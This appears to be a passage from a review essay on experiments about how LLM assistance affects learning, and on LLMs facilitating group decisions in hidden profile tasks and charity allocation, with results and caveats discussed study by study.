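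The AI group scored 17% lower (*d* = 0.74) and did not finish significantly faster, partly because some people spent a long time composing questions. With only 26 people in each group, the true effect size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.3. Shen and Tamkin attribute the other group's better scores to the errors they had to solve themselves.

### Why the results differ

| Experiment | AI help | Compared with | Unaided result |
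|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Explanation of each problem | Correct answer only | Better |
| Lira and colleagues | Rewritten letter | Practice alone | Better |
| Kreijkes and colleagues | Open chat about a passage | Taking notes | Worse |
| Bastani and colleagues | Open chat during exercises | Textbook and class notes | Worse |
| Shen and Tamkin | Assistant that can write all the code | Coding without AI | Worse |

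Much of the disagreement probably comes from what people did without the AI. In the two experiments with good results, the comparison group saw a bare answer or did a few minutes of unproductive practice. In the other three, it took notes, worked through exercises with a textbook, or debugged, all of which teach. When an LLM replaces useful work, it shows a benefit only if it teaches more than that work would have. This can't be the whole explanation, because the AI tool did at least as well as feedback from professional editors.

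Learning also depends on whether the AI's output shows how to do the task. People can see what makes a letter good by reading it, and an explanation in mathematics sets out a method, but the final answer to an equation doesn't show how to reach it. Lira and colleagues acknowledge this when they doubt that their result would extend to mathematics or programming. Pupils with GPT Base could ask for the answer and move on, whereas the researchers decided what Kumar's participants saw and when.

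The participants' aims also differed. Shen and Tamkin told programmers to finish as fast as possible, which gave them a good reason to let the assistant write the code. Lira's participants had just had a lesson on writing, and over 90% said they were at least somewhat motivated to improve.

These explanations rest on comparing experiments that differ in many ways, including participants' age, subject and model. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups within one experiment are better evidence. Bastani's two tutors both used GPT-4 with pupils at the same school, so the difference in harm must come from how the tutors behaved. Kumar's comparison varies only whether people try a problem before or after reading the explanation, and it favours trying first. But people who read the explanation first still learned more than those who saw only answers, which is hard to reconcile with the idea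 that any loss of effort cancels the benefit of help.

Shen and Tamkin's screen recordings suggest that how people use an open assistant also matters. The researchers sorted the roughly 26 programmers with AI into six patterns of use. Average quiz scores ranged from 24% to 39% in the three patterns where people relied most on the assistant to write or fix code, and from 65% to 86% in the three where people asked for explanations or asked only conceptual questions. People who had the AI generate code and then made sure they understood it scored highest. However, the groups were tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious or capable ones may have asked better questions and would have done well anyway.

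The same difficulty affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), an experiment with logic puzzles in which participants could request AI help between two unaided tests. Those who requested help did worse on the second test. The experiment showed more clearly that participants requested help more often when it cost them less.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025, and linked them to the entrants in two international competitions that ban AI and supervise contestants in person. The patterns are only correlational, but they are consistent with the competitions' qualifying rounds admitting people who use AI to supplement practice and excluding those who use it to replace practice.

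*AI Meets the Classroom* (2024) comes closer to measuring a lasting effect. In two laboratory experiments, access to an LLM made no significant difference to learning overall. In a field study, the researchers used changes in LLM availability that students did not control, and found a significant long-term decline in learning. In that study, they observed students using LLMs only to do work the students would otherwise have done themselves.

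## An LLM as facilitator of group decisions

In the experiments on search and learning, each participant worked alone. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) put an LLM into a live chat among five people who had to reach a decision together. As facilitator, the LLM guided the discussion without supplying facts about the options.

### The hidden profile task

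Groups often decide badly because their members mostly discuss what everyone already knows. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied this problem with the hidden profile task, in which each member's own information favours the wrong option and only the pooled information reveals the best one.

In this version, a committee of five chose one of three invented cities to host an event like the Olympics. There were ten facts about each city, and each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30. A good fact counts as +1, a bad one as −1 and a neutral one as 0, which gives these scores:

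| Facts seen by | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of three members | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Fourth member | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Fifth member | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Whole group together | 6 | 2 | 0 |

Eldoron is clearly the best city, yet Myloria looks best to every member. Only one or two members know about most of Eldoron's good points, such as its easy public transport, but all five know that it is humid. Everyone knows Myloria's good points, but few know about its traffic or confusing layout. A vote without discussion should therefore be unanimous for Myloria. To recognize that Eldoron is best, members have to tell each other things that the rest don't know.

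### Four ways to run the meeting

Alsobay and colleagues recruited 1,475 people in the United States through Prolific, an online research panel, and paid each a flat $3.75. The participants chatted by text in 281 groups for ten minutes. Members could see their own facts beside the chat but could not copy and paste them, so they had to choose what to type.

Seventy groups had no facilitator. Another 71 saw a one-time message saying that people might have different information and should encourage everyone to share it. A sixth participant facilitated 70 groups, and GPT-4o facilitated the remaining 70. The human and LLM facilitators had the same instructions, which were to first make sure that everyone was heard and shared what they knew, then tally the pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o received the transcript and posted a message every 90 seconds and whenever a member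 addressed it.

The human facilitators were untrained participants who had only just learned of their role, so the experiment doesn't show how an LLM compares with professional facilitators, who typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day in the United States.

### More facts, no better decisions

The preregistered measure was how many of the 30 facts a group mentioned. Groups with the LLM mentioned 2.9 more than groups with no facilitator (*d* = 0.61), 1.6 more than groups that saw the message, and 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. Neither the message nor the human facilitator made a significant difference.

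GPT-4o also did the counting. It agreed exactly with the researchers on 95% of the 272 messages they labelled by hand, and every disagreement was an implied mention that it missed. If the facilitator's questions led people to state facts more explicitly, the count would slightly overstate the gain.

When the LLM facilitated, members did not write more messages, but they included more facts in them. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the groups with the LLM and in 39% of those with no facilitator. The most likely reason members shared more facts is that the LLM called on them by name. It did so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for human facilitators, nearly a quarter of whom never did it. A layperson may find it awkward to tell a stranger that they have been quiet.

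The final decisions did not improve:

| | No facilitator | Message | Human | LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups that chose Eldoron | 31% | 21% | 30% | 23% |
| Groups whose shared facts favoured Eldoron | 60% | 48% | 47% | 63% |

None of the differences between conditions is statistically significant. Choosing at random would have selected Eldoron 33% of the time. A rough calculation from these percentages puts the LLM somewhere between 23 percentage points worse and 6 points better than no facilitator, so a small benefit is possible but a large one is unlikely.

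Even without a facilitator, 60% of groups shared enough facts for Eldoron to come out ahead, but only about half that many chose it. So a large part of the failure came after the facts had appeared in the chat, when a facilitator that only draws out facts can do little. The extra facts shared in groups with the LLM also hardly changed how often Eldoron came out ahead (63% of groups with the LLM, 60% without). Groups with the LLM covered the three cities more evenly, so some of the extra facts were presumably about Myloria and Cragnio.

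Alsobay and colleagues suggest that members formed an early preference for Myloria and judged later facts in light of it. Their statistical model of the choices is consistent with this account. Each additional point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while each additional point for Myloria cut those odds by about half. It took nearly two points for Eldoron to offset one for Myloria. The model is only descriptive, because the groups determined which facts came up. Extrapolated to a group that shared all 30 facts, it gives Eldoron about a two-in-three chance of being chosen, so sharing far more of the facts might have helped.

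Calling Myloria the wrong choice is also slightly harsh, because nobody told the groups to count every fact equally and they earned nothing extra for choosing Eldoron. In a separate survey, 119 people generally saw the good facts as good and the bad ones as bad, but someone who worries about athletes in humid weather could reasonably reject Eldoron.

Members rated the LLM above the human facilitators at getting people to share information (by 0.41 points on a five-point scale) and at summarising it (by 0.59). They also found it more distracting (by 0.38), perhaps because its messages averaged 79 words and the humans' averaged nine. Some members welcomed the prompting, while one felt "a bit pressured". People in all four conditions thought they had done the task well, although most groups had missed the best city, so their ratings, like the car shoppers', did not reveal the problem.

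Alsobay and colleagues released all 14,343 messages, along with the software they used, the Group-AI Interaction Laboratory (GRAIL). Other researchers can use GRAIL to run live group experiments with their own tasks and facilitators. They can also give the old transcripts to a new facilitator and see what it would have written, though not how the members would have responded.

### A facilitator that did improve decisions

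In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) reported a better result from another hidden profile task. They asked 138 three-person groups to choose one of three candidates for a professorship. Everyone knew that the right candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for that candidate.

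Without a facilitator, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) succeeded. With GPT-5 as facilitator, 56.5% succeeded, both when it wrote to the whole group and when it wrote to each member privately (26 of 46 in each case). With so few groups, the true gain for either version could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 44 percentage points. The researchers dropped 48 of their 186 groups, mostly because someone did not cast a final vote.

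This facilitator could intervene whenever someone posted a message, rather than on a fixed schedule. Each time, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: summarising the discussion, prompting a quiet member, and playing devil's advocate, which means arguing for another candidate when the group seems to agree too quickly. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that message; otherwise it wrote nothing. GPT-5 had a list of the topics on which each member held private information, so it could direct a question about a candidate's teaching to the right person. It did not have the candidates' ratings.

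More sharing can't fully explain the improvement. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed 2.3 private facts about the right candidate on average, and groups without a facilitator revealed 1.7. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which is not significantly more than 1.7, but they did just as well as groups with a shared one.

The summaries may have helped members use the information they had shared. GPT-5 was instructed to list how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate. Since the group had to pick the candidate with the most exceptional ratings, making this tally was close to working out the answer from the facts in the chat.

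Some of the gain may also come from greater agreement more than from better judgment. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if its vote was unanimous, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously. If two members were already right, persuading the third to join them would change the group's score from incorrect to correct. Alsobay and colleagues scored the majority's choice, so the same change would not have affected their results.

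### Which difference mattered

The gap between the two results is too large to put down to chance alone, but the experiments differ in many ways:

| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | Five | Three |
| Favourite before discussion | Same wrong city for everyone | A different candidate for each member, one of them right |
| Decision rule | None stated | Most "exceptional" ratings |
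| Pay | Flat fee | Bonus for a correct unanimous vote |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Timing | Every 90 seconds | When GPT-5 judged it useful |
| Interventions | Drawing people out, keeping score | Summaries, prompts, devil's advocate |
| Facilitator had a list of who knew what | No | Yes |

Neither study isolates which of these mattered. The bonus and the decision rule can't have produced the gain by themselves, though they may have made the facilitator's help more effective. Córdova's groups without a facilitator had both and still succeeded only a third of the time.

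In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (1992), Stasser and Stewart gave students a murder mystery with the critical clues divided among them. Of the groups that believed they had enough evidence to identify the culprit, 67% did so, compared with 35% of those that believed the evidence was insufficient. People seem to look harder for missing clues when they know there is an answer to find, as Córdova's participants did.

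Paying participants for good decisions has worked less well. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, Lightle, Kagel and Arkes paid students according to a stated scoring rule, but groups working from memory still mostly chose badly. Members misremembered facts that only they had seen, so nobody could correct them. Groups that kept their information sheets nearly always chose well. Participants in both LLM experiments could see their facts throughout, so forgetting was probably not their main problem.

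Members' initial beliefs may matter more than either the rule or the bonus. Groups rarely solve a hidden profile when everyone starts with the same wrong favourite, and they do better when members disagree. Córdova's task was a mild version of this problem because one member in three already had reason to support the right candidate. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that a shared wrong favourite would have made the task harder. In Alsobay's groups, by contrast, no member had a reason to argue for Eldoron.

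A devil's advocate could fill that gap. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, an experiment with human teams, teams with a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the profile is more strongly hidden, as it was in Alsobay's task. The obvious next experiment is to use Córdova's facilitator with groups choosing between Alsobay's cities, which would separate the effect of the facilitator from that of the task. GRAIL should make this experiment fairly easy to run.

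### Relying on a facilitator that has no answer

In the car experiments, overreliance meant accepting a wrong cargo figure. A group can't copy an answer from a facilitator that has no facts about the options, but it can leave the facilitator to run the discussion, which includes noticing who has been silent and remembering what people have said. The risk is that members stop keeping track themselves and assume that the facilitator's summary is complete.

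Alsobay and colleagues found little evidence that facilitators invented facts. Their software flagged only two of 1,133 messages from human and LLM facilitators as containing a fact that no member had yet mentioned, and both flags came from counting errors. But the check covers only the 30 facts on the list and doesn't detect omissions. Neither experiment had groups make another decision without the facilitator, so neither shows whether people learn to run a discussion better or, as Córdova and colleagues fear, lose the ability to organise themselves.

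A facilitator can also influence a decision without having an answer of its own. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three divided real donations among charities. Groups with one type of LLM facilitator gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points lower than groups without a facilitator did. The transcripts suggest that the LLMs often repeated members' unusual proposals, which gave those proposals more weight. Since there is no correct way to divide the money, no one could have caught this effect by checking a group's decision.

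Facilitation did not significantly increase agreement, which was already high, but participants preferred it. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although messages were no more evenly divided among members than before. This doesn't contradict Alsobay's finding about quiet members, because Parisi and colleagues counted messages, not new facts. In a hidden profile task, a single message from a quiet member can matter more than many from a talkative one if it adds a new fact.

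Quiet members who are afraid to disagree may need a different kind of help. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 24 groups whose members had unequal power. Counterarguments written by an LLM made the atmosphere more flexible and members in the minority more satisfied. Those members participated more when the LLM passed on their views for them.

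Other systems go beyond facilitation and write the group's conclusion. The Habermas Machine, an LLM-based system from Google DeepMind, drafts a statement from members' written opinions and revises it after they criticise it. According to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), it outperformed human mediators at finding common ground and left groups less divided. Its revised statements also tended to give minority views more than their proportional weight. Because members receive a finished text that they can accept without checking, the kind of overreliance seen in the car experiments becomes possible again.
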